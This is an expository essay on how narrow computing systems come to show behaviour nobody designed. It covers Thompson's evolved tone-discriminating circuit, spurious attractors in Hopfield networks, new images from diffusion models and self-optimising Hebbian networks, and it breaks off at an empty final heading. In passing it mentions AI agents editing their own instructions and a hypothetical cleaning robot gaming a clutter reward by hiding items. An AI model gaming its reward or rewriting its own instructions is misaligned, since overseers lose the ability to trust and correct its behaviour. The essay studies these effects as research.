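# How systems built to store data or recognise patterns acquire behaviour nobody designed

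## The claim and the terms it needs

A narrow component is a computing system designed and tested for one bounded task, such as recalling a stored pattern, sorting images or predicting the next letter of a text. Some narrow components later do things that nobody designed. Physicists, evolutionary-computation researchers and machine-learning researchers have each studied how this happens, mostly in separate literatures. Their examples range from the memory networks of the 1980s to AI agents that edit their own instructions. In each case, the connections, the stored contents or the incoming data can still change after the designer has finished.

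In a well-documented early case from the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a genetic algorithm to find one instead of designing it himself. A genetic algorithm is a search that copies, mixes and mutates the better candidates in a population. Here the candidates were configurations of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can rewire. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) explains that the search had a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64 chip to work with. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells computed and which neighbours it took its input from. The algorithm began with 50 random strings and loaded each onto the real chip for scoring. It then kept the best one and bred 49 replacements, favouring high scorers as parents.

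The task is harder than it sounds, because Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell passes a signal along in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to produce a sense of duration out of components that are tens of thousands of times too fast. For the score, he played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and summed the output voltage over each burst:

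fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts) |

Here iₜ is the summed voltage for burst t, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that Thompson tuned so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. The formula rewards a difference in output between the two tones, however the circuit produces it.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one essentially copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect except for rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100.

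Thompson then froze cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each freeze that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no wired path to the output. Most of these unwired cells caused small faults when frozen, such as a stray pulse or a short delay, but one degraded the circuit severely, although no other cell took its computed value as an input. Thompson suspected an interaction through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells. Chip designers normally rule out such effects by following conventions that keep every cell at a clean 0 or 1, but the genetic algorithm followed no such conventions. A later digital simulation of the circuit never reproduced the discrimination, as one would expect if it modelled the circuit's logic but not the physical behaviour of the silicon.

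The circuit depended on local physics, but retellings tend to exaggerate how much. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, reports that it worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory. Thompson himself found that it worked perfectly across the ten-degree range it had been exposed to during evolution, and that at 43.0°C and 23.5°C it made errors on one of the tones a small fraction of the time. When he moved the population to another region of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and it took only 100 more generations to restore full performance.

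### The argument

Thompson's circuit illustrates the first step of a longer argument about narrow components:

1. What a system does depends on its dynamics (the rules by which its state changes from one moment to the next), not on its intended purpose.
2. If the system can change its connections, its stored contents or its inputs, its behaviour can change after design.
3. Some of these changes are of a new kind, not just better or worse performance at the old task.
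4. Nobody can reliably foretell which changes will come, or when.

The conclusion is that a narrow purpose is weak evidence of lasting narrow behaviour.

The circuit is good evidence for premise 1, because the manufacturer intended the cells to do digital logic, but the transistors inside them still behaved according to semiconductor physics. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because the genetic algorithm rewired the circuit from outside, and the wiring did not change after the algorithm stopped. It is almost no evidence for premise 3, because selection favoured telling two tones apart from start to finish, and the final circuit does that.

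A surprising method is easy to mistake for a new kind of behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them. One is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo played on the fifth line in a position where Go teachers recommend the third or fourth, and some players assumed the operator had made a mistake. The move changed how people play Go, but AlphaGo was still trying to win, as its designers intended. Premise 3 needs examples of a new kind of behaviour, and the simplest candidates are memory networks that settle into states nobody stored. The collection also can't be used to estimate how common surprising behaviour is, because its editors chose the cases for being surprising.

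Premise 4 is probably the easiest to dispute, but the conclusion depends on it less than one might think. If engineers could forecast every change in a system, their confidence would rest on the forecast and still very little on the system's original purpose. Premise 4 adds urgency because, without a forecast, people have to rely on monitoring or on limiting what the system can change.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence is weak here when that ratio is close to 1. Engineers design nearly every component for a bounded task, including the components that later drift, so a narrow design is about as common among components that drift as among those that don't. The ratio for narrow design is therefore close to 1.

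Passing tests helps more, though only for the kinds of input that the tests cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a short proof of this limit. Two rules can agree on all the training data and give opposite answers on a set of inputs that occurs only in use. A learner that sees only the training data must produce the same predictor whichever rule is correct, so it is wrong on the new inputs for at least one of the rules. A tester who works only from the old inputs has the same problem. This hardly matters for a pocket calculator, since nothing in it changes and its inputs are all of one kind, but the concern grows with the number of things that can change.

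This matters in practice to anyone who wants AI systems to stay within their purpose, because developers often reason from purpose when they assemble a system. They may note that one part only predicts text, another only stores notes, and both passed their tests. Then they connect the parts, add tools and retrain on fresh data. Even before that, training acts on a score that can differ from what the designer had in mind. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter, which could lead it to put things away in the wrong cabinets.

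### Networks, weights and attention heads

Most of the evidence on premises 2 to 4 comes from neural networks, and one small network is enough to introduce the terms. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a language model with 3.6 million adjustable numbers on a file of Shakespeare. Given the characters so far, the model assigned a probability to each possible next character.

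A neural network is made of simple connected units, each holding a number. To compute its number, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The weights are the strengths of the connections, and they make up nearly all of the network's adjustable numbers. They start out random, so a network built to produce text produces gibberish at first.

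Training changes them. Say the input ends in "th", the next character in the file is "e", and the network gave "e" a probability of 0.01. The loss is a number for how bad that prediction was, here the negative logarithm of the probability: −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Had the network given "e" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7. For every weight w, the training program works out how the loss L would respond to a tiny change in w, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

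w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

The constant η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times on different stretches of text. Nobody writes down a rule of English spelling, and whatever the network learns about spelling exists as a pattern of weights.

A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. It keeps a list of numbers for every position in the input and revises those lists layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. In "th", the list at the last position starts out with information about "h" and where it stands, and after an "h" the letters "a", "e" and "i" are all plausible. An attention head can bring in the "t". It computes a matching score between the current position i and each position j up to and including i, and converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1:

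aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The q and k are short lists of d numbers that the network computes from each position using its trained weights. The head then blends information from the positions in those proportions, which together are called its attention pattern. If the proportion for "t" is 0.9, the blend is mostly information about "t", and later layers can raise the probability of "e".

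A transformer's connection weights stay fixed once training ends, but it computes its attention patterns anew for each input, so it routes information differently when the input changes. This is one reason premise 2 counts inputs alongside connections and stored contents.

### Three senses of emergence

People often call a change of a new kind "emergent". The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

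The oldest of the three comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that scientists need new laws and concepts at each level of complexity, from particle physics up through chemistry to psychology. He accepted that the same fundamental laws apply at every level, but argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not make anyone able to rebuild the rest from them. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. Some of his examples show how a difference in size can produce a difference in kind. An ammonia molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, heavier molecules of the same shape do so more slowly or not measurably, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms made by a living thing never does. Anderson also noted that the transitions between such regimes are mathematically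 sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system.

In philosophy, *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a large-scale feature of a system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's small-scale rules and outside conditions, but only by simulation. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One five-cell starting shape, the R pentomino, produces scattered smaller patterns for a long time, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run the game.

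He contrasted this with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers over its parts that do not come from the parts, and which he found "uncomfortably like magic". None of the four premises requires strong emergence. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to Wilson (2013), among others, the objection that weak emergence's criterion, "not derivable except by simulation", may describe what people can know rather than what exists. Bedau had already argued that even an ideal calculator would have to simulate. For premise 4, this dispute matters less than the practical point that a simulation run in advance is itself a forecast. A weakly emergent change is unforeseeable only where nobody can run a faithful copy ahead of time, or where the outside conditions are unknown.

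In AI, an ability is usually called emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, as Wei and colleagues (2022) defined it in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. In Hong and Hong's summary of the evidence, accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic and translation stayed low across a range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Researchers dispute how many of those steep rises come from the way the tests are scored. This definition implies neither of the older two senses. An ability could be missing in small models, present in large ones and still easy to predict by extending a curve.

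Zhao tightens the size-based sense by requiring anyone who claims emergence to name a sequence of models and an observable. The observable is an average score:

Aₛ(λ) = E[ m(Mₛ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from Dλ

Mₛ is the model when the factor being varied, which may be size, training time or variety of data, has value s. Dλ is the set of test questions for task condition λ, and m is the scoring rule. A different scoring rule can give a different curve for the same models. In Zhao's scheme, each finite curve may be smooth, as long as the curves approach one that changes sharply at some critical point, just as Anderson's transitions are sharp only in the infinite limit. Zhao's stronger claim, mechanistic emergence, also requires researchers to identify an internal mechanism that differs in kind from the earlier one. Removing the new mechanism should remove the ability.

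Under this stricter definition, emergent behaviour is behaviour that the designers did not specify and that is absent at one value of a stated variable and present at another. For the Shakespeare model, the variable can be the training step and the observable can be the number of correctly spelled words in the output. Hong and Hong report a fairly abrupt change from letter fragments to real words, which the loss curve doesn't show. Their result comes from one small model and a measure they chose themselves, but because the variable and the observable are both stated, others can repeat the experiment and dispute the result.

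The same test gives mixed results for the tone circuit. With generation number as the variable and Thompson's fitness score as the observable, tone discrimination is absent at generation 0 and present by generation 3,500. But Thompson specified tone discrimination in the fitness formula, so it doesn't qualify. Nobody specified the circuit's dependence on unwired cells, but Thompson reported the freezing test only for the final circuit, so it is unknown when that dependence appeared or whether it came suddenly. Freezing the same cells in the best circuit of every hundredth generation would have answered both questions.

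## Memory networks that produce states nobody stored

An associative memory is a network that recovers a whole stored pattern from a partial or noisy one. The best-known kind is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It is designed only for recall, and its rules fit into three short formulas. A reader with pencil and paper can find every state in which a small Hopfield network can come to rest, and most of these can be states that nobody stored.

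### Storage, recall and energy

The network has N units, each in state +1 or −1, and every unit has a connection to every other unit. A pattern is a list of N such values, for instance the black and white pixels of a small picture. To store some patterns, the designer sets the weights by Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens the connection between two units when they are in the same state and weakens it when they differ:

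wᵢⱼ = Σ ξᵢξⱼ, summed over the stored patterns, with wᵢᵢ = 0

Here ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a stored pattern. If two units agree in two patterns and differ in a third, the weight between them is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. No unit connects to itself.

For recall, the user sets the units to a damaged copy of a pattern and lets the network update one unit at a time. The chosen unit adds up the states of the others, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, and takes the sign of the total:

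hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, then xᵢ ← sign(hᵢ)

The total hᵢ is the field on unit i. If it is exactly zero, the unit stays as it is.

Hopfield showed that this process must stop by giving each state x a number, its energy:

E(x) = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i, so the terms in the energy that contain xᵢ add up to −xᵢhᵢ. A unit flips only when its state and its field have opposite signs. Those terms equal +|hᵢ| before the flip and −|hᵢ| after it, so each flip lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|. The network has only 2ᴺ possible states, so the energy can't keep falling for ever, and eventually no single flip lowers it.

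An attractor is a stable state that the network settles into from nearby states, and its basin of attraction is the set of states that lead to it. Recall works when the damaged copy lies in the basin of the right pattern.

### An example with eight units

The table shows eight units and three patterns, A, B and C, chosen so that each unit gets a different combination of signs. The last column gives the majority sign across the three patterns for each unit.

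| Unit | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | − | + |
| 3 | + | − | + | + |
| 4 | + | − | − | − |
| 5 | − | + | + | + |
| 6 | − | + | − | − |
| 7 | − | − | + | − |
| 8 | − | − | − | − |

The energy is easiest to compute from overlaps. The overlap of a state with a pattern is the number of units on which they agree minus the number on which they differ. With a, b and c for the overlaps with A, B and C, the formula for the energy becomes

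E = −½ (a² + b² + c² − 24)

where the 24 (three patterns times eight units) removes the self-connections. Any two of the stored patterns agree on exactly half of the units. If the network is in state A, the overlaps are therefore 8, 0 and 0, and the energy is −½ (64 − 24) = −20. States B and C have the same energy.

The majority state agrees with each stored pattern on six units and differs on two, so all three overlaps are 4 and the energy is −½ (48 − 24) = −12. That is higher than the stored patterns' energy of −20, but the network can't leave the majority state. The field is +9 on unit 1, −9 on unit 8, and +1 or −1 on each of the other six, always with the same sign as the unit's current state, so flipping any one unit would raise the energy. The majority state is a spurious state, an attractor that was never stored.

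Spurious states can also capture a cue that is nearly right. Start with A and flip unit 1, which gives a state of energy −10. Two units now disagree with their fields: unit 1, with a field of +5, and unit 8, with a field of +1. If unit 1 updates first, the network returns to A. If unit 8 updates first, the energy drops to −12 and the network is stuck in another spurious state, the majority vote of A, the inverse of B and the inverse of C. With a random order of updates, the two outcomes are equally likely. (If all units update at once, the network alternates for ever between two damaged copies of A. The guarantee that the process stops holds only for updates made one at a time.)

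This network has 14 attractors. Three are the stored patterns, and the other 11 are spurious. Three of the spurious attractors are the stored patterns' inverses, with every sign reversed. The other eight are majority votes, each combining A or its inverse, B or its inverse, and C or its inverse. With only A stored, the attractors are A and its inverse. Storing B adds B and its inverse. Storing C adds C, its inverse and all eight majority votes at once.

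### How much a network can hold

The three patterns in the example don't disturb one another, because any two of them agree on exactly half of the units. Random patterns agree on half only on average, and the deviations act as noise. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much noise a network can tolerate. When a network of N units is in one of its K stored patterns, that pattern contributes N − 1 to the field on each unit, in the right direction. The other patterns contribute a random amount, typically about √(KN). Keeping the first contribution at least 2.576 times the second holds the chance of a wrong flip below 1% per unit, and limits K to N/2.576², or about 0.15N.

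That is close to the accepted value. Pham (2026) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that Hopfield found a limit of roughly 0.15 patterns per unit by experiment. In 1985 Amit and colleagues calculated about 0.14 with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 140 random patterns. Beyond the limit, interference destroys the stored patterns all at once. Patterns that resemble one another, as real images do, interfere even more.

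The limit belongs to Hebbian storage and the quadratic energy, and a designer can raise it by changing either. A dense associative memory changes the energy. It replaces the squares of the overlaps with a function F that grows faster:

E(x) = −Σ F(overlap of x with ξ), summed over the stored patterns

With F(m) = ½m², this is Hopfield's energy, apart from a constant. If F is cubic, the number of patterns the network can hold grows as N² instead of N, and the same noise estimate gives about 50,000 patterns for 1,000 units. If F is exponential, the number grows as 2^(N/2).

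A steeper F helps because it favours one large overlap over several moderate ones. With F(m) = m³ in the eight-unit example, the stored pattern C has energy −512 and the majority state has energy −192. Flipping unit 2 in the majority state changes its overlaps with A, B and C from 4, 4 and 4 to 2, 2 and 6, which lowers the energy to −232. Flipping unit 7 next gives C. The majority state is therefore no longer an attractor, although the stored patterns are the same.

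For decades researchers treated spurious states as defects, and Hopfield helped devise an "unlearning" procedure that raises their energy. More recent work, which Pham reviews, shows that they can be useful. If the stored patterns share a common structure, an overloaded network can form new attractors close to unstored examples from the same source.

### The same energy in image generators

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, a program adds random noise to images, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network estimates. In effect, the network gives the downhill direction on an energy landscape whose low points are likely images.

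Krotov and colleagues show what this landscape would be if the network learned its finite training set perfectly:

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β |x − ξ|²), summed over the training images ξ

This is also the energy of a dense associative memory, with the training images as the stored patterns. In the memory, β is a constant that sets how sharply the valleys separate. In the diffusion model, it equals 1/(2s²), where s² is the noise variance at that stage, so the valleys get sharper as the noise decreases.

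Two training points are enough to produce a minimum that is neither of them. Put them at −1 and +1 on a line. The energy is then

E(x) = x² + 1 − (1/β) log(2 cosh 2βx)

and its slope is 2x − 2 tanh(2βx). At β = 2 the slope is zero at three places. Two are minima at about ±0.999, almost exactly on the training points, and the third is a hilltop at 0. At β = 0.25 the slope is zero only at 0, which is now the bottom of a single valley halfway between the points. The change happens at β = ½, where s = 1. In other words, the two valleys merge once the typical size of the noise exceeds half the distance between the points.

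This merger alone can't explain new images, because the noise falls to zero by the end of generation and the valleys separate again. Krotov and colleagues accept that the ideal process must end at training data points, and Pham states that a perfectly accurate network would return only training images. So a diffusion model that produces anything new has failed to learn its training set exactly. Judging by the theory of memory, this failure might produce extra valleys and then merged ones, but only experiments on real networks can show whether it does.

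### What happens as the training set grows

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) ran those experiments in *Memorization to Generalization*, starting with points on a circle of radius 1, where they could plot the whole energy landscape. A model trained on 2 points had its minima at those two points. Minima that matched no training point first appeared in a model trained on 9 points. With 1,000 points, the model's outputs lay close to the circle all the way round. This agrees with the formula for infinitely many points, in which the energy depends only on the distance from the centre, R, and is approximately (R − 1)² for large β. Every point on the circle then has the same, lowest energy, so the separate minima have merged into a continuous ring.

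They then used four collections of real images: handwritten digits, items of clothing, small colour photographs and churches. For each collection they trained 38 models on training sets ranging from 2 images to the full collection, and had each model generate four times as many images as its training set contained.

Nobody can plot the landscape for images, so Pham and colleagues inferred it from duplicates. They count a generated image as memorised if it is nearly identical to a training image, as spurious if it matches no training image but does match another generated image, and as generalised if it matches neither. The reasoning behind the spurious category is that two runs from different random noise would hardly ever arrive at the same new image unless that image lay at the bottom of its own valley. In a flat trough, each run ends somewhere slightly different.

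One of the spurious images is a shirt with a single sleeve. The model generated it more than once, but Pham and colleagues found no match for it in the training set, which had many shirts with two sleeves and many with none. Another spurious image is an aeroplane with a large wing that the matching training images lack.

On all four collections, small training sets gave mostly copies and large ones gave mostly one-off new images. Spurious images were most common in between. For the colour photographs, they peaked at about 4% of all outputs when the training set had 5,862 images. A smaller model, with 8.9 million adjustable numbers instead of 35.7 million, reached the peak at 2,568 images. This is consistent with the smaller network running out of room for separate memories sooner.

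The exact percentages deserve little weight. When Pham and colleagues increased the number of generated images from four to eight times the size of the training set, the spurious share at the same training size rose from 4% to roughly 6%. A valley that the model rarely reaches may produce only one image in the smaller sample, and the test then counts that image as generalised. Pham and colleagues also set the thresholds for "nearly identical" by hand at each training size, after looking at the borderline images.

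A second measurement, which doesn't itself look for duplicates, is how much noise can be added to a generated image before the model can no longer remove it and return to the same image. Memorised images generally survived the most noise and generalised images the least, with spurious images in between. That ordering fits the idea that spurious images have real basins of attraction, though the images were still sorted into these groups using the duplicate test.

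Other measurements fit the memory picture less well. In the eight-unit network, the majority votes have higher energy than the stored patterns, but in the models trained on colour photographs, spurious images had the lowest average energy of the three groups during the transition. Pham and colleagues also measured how sharply the landscape curves around each image, expecting sharp valleys for copies and flat ground for new images. This separated the groups on some collections, but they report heavy overlap for the colour photographs throughout the transition. They also do not claim that spurious images are blends of stored ones, as the majority vote is. Their definition requires only that a spurious image has a basin and matches no training image.

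All of these models are small by current standards. The duplicate test is impractical for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, because it would require generating and comparing too many images. Pham and colleagues instead picked a few outputs by hand and measured the curvature around them. In one case, the model repeatedly produced a room much like the one in a training image, but with a different rug and curtains of another colour. They call these images candidates for spurious states, which seems right because nobody has checked them against the full training set.

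In his thesis, Pham found a similar transition in diffusion models trained on text. The models had about 24, 135 and 384 million adjustable numbers. He replaced some of the words in a sentence with random ones and tested whether the model could restore the original. Models trained on little data restored their training sentences but failed to restore sentences they had never seen. As the training set grew, they restored training sentences less often and unseen sentences more often, until the two rates met. Larger models needed more data to reach that point. These models have no explicit energy function, so basins of attraction can evidently form without one.

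### Other explanations for new images

None of this shows that spurious states cause a model to generalise. Pham says that they mark the onset of generalisation, but that he has not proved they cause it. Spurious states and generalisation could both result from something else, such as a network having too few adjustable numbers to store each training image separately. The evidence also comes from closely connected researchers, since Pham is an author of all three works and Krotov of two.

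A perfect learner would only copy its training images, so any explanation of new images has to identify what keeps real networks from learning perfectly. Pham points to the network's structure, its capacity and the way training adjusts it. Several researchers he and his colleagues cite have looked for the source of new images in these factors. Kamb and Ganguli developed a theory of creativity for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute generalisation to the kind of representation the networks form, and Vastola attributes it to the effect of noise on what they learn.

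More than one of these accounts could explain the one-sleeved shirt. A network that evaluates an image mainly region by region could produce such a shirt without any overloaded memory, because each side looks right on its own. That explanation would still need to account for why separate runs from different noise end at the same shirt. The accounts may not even conflict, since the form of the network could be why its landscape has valleys there. To tell them apart, one could keep the number of parameters and the training set fixed and change only how far across the image each filter reaches. If the spurious peak moved a long way, capacity alone couldn't be the explanation.

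### A new behaviour or a new description?

Krotov and colleagues describe the creativity of diffusion models as a failure of recall. They compare it to a person's vivid memory of hearing about President Kennedy's assassination from someone who, according to the records, was elsewhere at the time. One could object that "failure" and "creativity" are only labels for the same process.

That objection supports premise 1. The rule that restores a damaged A is the same rule that traps the network in a majority vote, and it makes no reference to recall. The network doesn't record which patterns the designer chose. Storing the inverse of A instead of A gives exactly the same weights, because both signs in each product change together. Which of the two counts as spurious depends only on which one the designer meant to store. The eight-unit network is therefore very strong evidence that behaviour follows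 from a system's dynamics and not from its purpose, at least for systems of this kind.

Premise 3 is harder to judge. The objection succeeds for the inverses, which differ from the stored patterns only in name. But the majority votes have a different energy from the stored patterns, match no stored pattern or inverse, and appear with three stored patterns but not with two. They meet the definition of emergent behaviour, with the number of stored patterns as the variable and the number of such attractors as the observable. They don't meet Zhao's stricter standard of mechanistic emergence, because the network still only lowers its energy one flip at a time. They also offer no support for premise 4, because anyone with the weights can work them out in advance.

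Diffusion models are a better case for premise 3 in that their change from copying to producing new images matters to users, to the owners of the training images and to people whose photographs are among them. The change comes from adding data, with no change to the training program. (In grokking, a sudden late rise in accuracy on unseen cases, the change comes from longer training instead.) They are a worse case in that the designers of an image generator want new images. The training score rewards copying, so new images depart from what it rewards, but they are hardly behaviour that nobody planned. Only the repeated, unmatched images at the transition fit that description, and they made up a few per cent of the outputs in the case with the clearest figures.

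These experiments support Premise 2 less than the curves might suggest. Pham and colleagues trained a separate model for each training-set size, so no single model went from copying training examples to producing new ones while in use. The Hopfield network's weights also stay fixed until someone stores another pattern, unless the network keeps applying the Hebbian rule to the states it settles into.

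## Memory networks that learn from their own states

In self-optimisation, a Hopfield network keeps applying Hebbian learning to the states it settles into by itself, and after many rounds it settles into lower-energy states than before. Watson, Buckley and Mills described this effect in a 2009 technical report, *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*. In *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems* (2011), they presented it as a general account of how systems of interacting parts can resolve their internal conflicts. Self-optimisation is a clean test of premise 2 because the weights change while the network runs, by a rule that uses only the network's own states.

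### The loop

In 1985, Hopfield and David Tank introduced a second use of the Hopfield network, in which the weights express the constraints of a problem instead of stored patterns. For example, a puzzle in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth can be represented with one unit per person (+1 for truthful, −1 for lying). If Alice says that Dan is a liar, exactly one of them is truthful, so the weight between their units is negative. If Dan says that Bob is truthful, both are truthful or both are lying, so the weight is positive. The more constraints a state breaks, the higher its energy, so low-energy states are good answers.

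However, the network stops at the first state that no single flip improves, and a hard problem has many such states. When Hopfield and Tank used their network to look for the shortest route through ten cities, it found one of the two best routes in only about half of the trials.

Watson and his co-authors added learning to this procedure:

1. Set every unit to +1 or −1 at random.
2. Let the network settle, one unit at a time.
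3. Change every weight slightly by the Hebbian rule, wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ + α sᵢsⱼ, where s is the current state and α is a small learning rate.
4. Randomise the units again, keep the weights, and repeat.

Some versions apply step 3 once per restart and others at every time step. The effect is nearly the same as long as the network spends most of its time in an attractor.

The experimenter saves a copy of the original weights and uses it to compute the energy of every final state. Energies computed with the updated weights would not show whether the answers had improved, because the Hebbian rule lowers the energy of any state, good or bad, that it is applied to.

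### Why unvisited states get deeper

It isn't obvious that this should help, because the network is memorising mediocre answers, which distorts the problem it is supposed to solve. The explanation starts from a fact that Watson and colleagues point out: the energy of a state under the current weights is its energy under the original weights plus its energy under the learned changes.

Suppose the network learns a state t once. The weight between units i and j changes by α tᵢtⱼ, and putting this into the energy formula gives the change in energy of any other state s:

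ΔE(s) = −½ α Σ tᵢtⱼsᵢsⱼ (over i ≠ j) = −½ α (m² − N)

Here m is the overlap of s with t. The N term removes the self-connections and is the same for every state, so the square of the overlap determines which states gain relative to the others.

For example, suppose the eight-unit network with stored patterns A, B and C settles into A and learns with α = 0.1. The energy of A falls from −20 to −22.8. B and C have no overlap with A, and their energy rises to −19.6. The majority state has an overlap of 4 with A, so its energy falls from −12 to −12.4, although the network hasn't visited that state.

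A single visit always deepens the visited state most, but over many visits an unvisited state can be deepened more. Consider a network of 100 units in 20 modules of five, where strong connections fix the pattern inside each module except that all five signs can be reversed together. Suppose, as a simplification, that each time the network settles, each module independently has a 60% chance of being the same way round as in the best overall state. The deepening from each visit, measured by squared overlap, then averages 880 for the best state and 515 for a typical other visited state. Each visited state also gains 100² = 10,000, once, from its overlap with itself. The best state therefore starts well behind, draws level after 26 visits and stays ahead from then on. The chance that any given visit lands exactly on the best state is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so the network has almost certainly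 never been in that state by the time it becomes the most deepened.

In effect, the learned weights record how often each pair of units agrees across the visited states. Each visited state is a poor answer, but most pairs are right slightly more often than chance, and the mistakes differ from one state to the next. Learning from these states works only if they share parts with better ones.

Woodward, Froese and Ikegami (2014) identify a second contributing factor in *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns*. Deeper valleys in these networks tend to have wider basins, so random starts reach good states more often than bad ones, and learning reinforces the good states more. As a valley deepens, its basin also widens and more starts reach it, until only a single attractor and its inverse remain.

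Two experiments in the 2009 report show this. In the first, 100 units sat in a ring, with positive connections that weakened with distance, so all units had the same sign in the best state. Without learning, the network ended up in blocks of opposite sign. Over 5,000 restarts, learning strengthened the connections within blocks, which allowed larger blocks to form until one filled the ring.

The second used 20 modules of five units with only positive connections. When the connections between modules are weak enough, this network has 2²⁰ (about a million) local optima, and only two of them are the best. Watson and colleagues found that a plain network took on average about 100 times as long as a learning network to first reach a best state. In the time the learning network needed, the plain one had about a 1% chance of visiting a best state, so the learning network can't have succeeded by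 memorising an earlier visit. Watson and colleagues call this predicting the location of good states rather than recalling it.

The advantage depends on the strength of the connections between modules. If they are strong, the local optima disappear and both networks succeed easily. If they are extremely weak, the settled states carry almost no information about how the modules should fit together, and learning is nearly as slow as random restarts. (The best state is then hardly better than the others anyway.)

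### The standard simulation and its four regimes

Later papers mostly use a network of 100 units in 20 modules of five, with weights inside a module set at random to +1 or −1 and weights between modules set at random to +0.1 or −0.1. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, ran the network from 50 random starts without learning and 50 with it, for 1,000 time steps each. Without learning, the network stopped at many different energies, but with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, every start led to the same state, at a lower energy. Weber, Koch and Froese (2022), in *Scaling up the self-optimization model by means of on-the-fly computation of weights*, saw similar behaviour in a network of 10,000 units in 25 modules of 400.

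The learning rule acts at every step, so its effects add up even at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Over 1,000 restarts of 1,000 steps each, the weight between two units that always agree grows by 0.5, which is five times the size of a connection between modules and half the size of one inside a module. Learning at this rate can therefore change how the modules fit together while leaving much of their internal structure intact.

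The outcome changes with the rate. Weber and her co-authors call a final state novel if it lies outside the range of states that the network reached before learning. They call it appropriate if the network has converged on one attractor and the energy of that attractor is below the earlier average. This gives four regimes, in order of increasing learning rate:

| Learning rate | Final state | Novel | Appropriate |
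|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Many different attractors, as before | No | No |
| Near the best value | One attractor, with energy below the earlier range | Yes | Yes |
| Higher | One attractor, with low energy but within the earlier range | No | Yes |
| Too high | One attractor, with energy above the earlier average | Yes | No |

The boundaries between the regimes depend strongly on the particular sequence of random starts, so Weber and her co-authors repeated the simulation with 2,000 sequences at each of 72 learning rates. Before learning, the final energies averaged −127.2 with a standard deviation of 7.0. The best rate was about 4 × 10⁻⁷, with these results:

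| Final energy below the earlier average by at least | One restart without learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.5% | 99.6% |
| 2 standard deviations | 1.8% | 93.7% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 65.4% |

The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because one column describes a single restart and the other describes a network that has already used 1,000 restarts for learning. A plain network that ran 1,000 restarts and kept its best result would reach the first two levels almost every time. It would reach the third about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), although that number is sensitive to the rounding of the 0.1%. The percentages do show that, after learning, the network reaches a good state from nearly any start, and nobody has to keep a list of the best results so far. The hundredfold speed-up in the 2009 report is better evidence that learning finds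 states that repeated sampling would miss, though it comes from a problem with an unusually regular structure. All the percentages come from one random set of original weights, so they may not carry over to other problems.

More restarts can make up for a low learning rate. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, the network failed to converge in 1,000 learning restarts, but it reached a novel low-energy state when Weber and colleagues ran 17,000. The total weight change probably explains this. At that rate, the weight between two units that always agree grows by only 0.03 over 1,000 restarts but by 0.51 over 17,000, almost exactly what the standard rate produces in 1,000. More restarts cannot help if the rate is too high, because the learned weights then overwrite the problem.

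### Settling on the wrong answer

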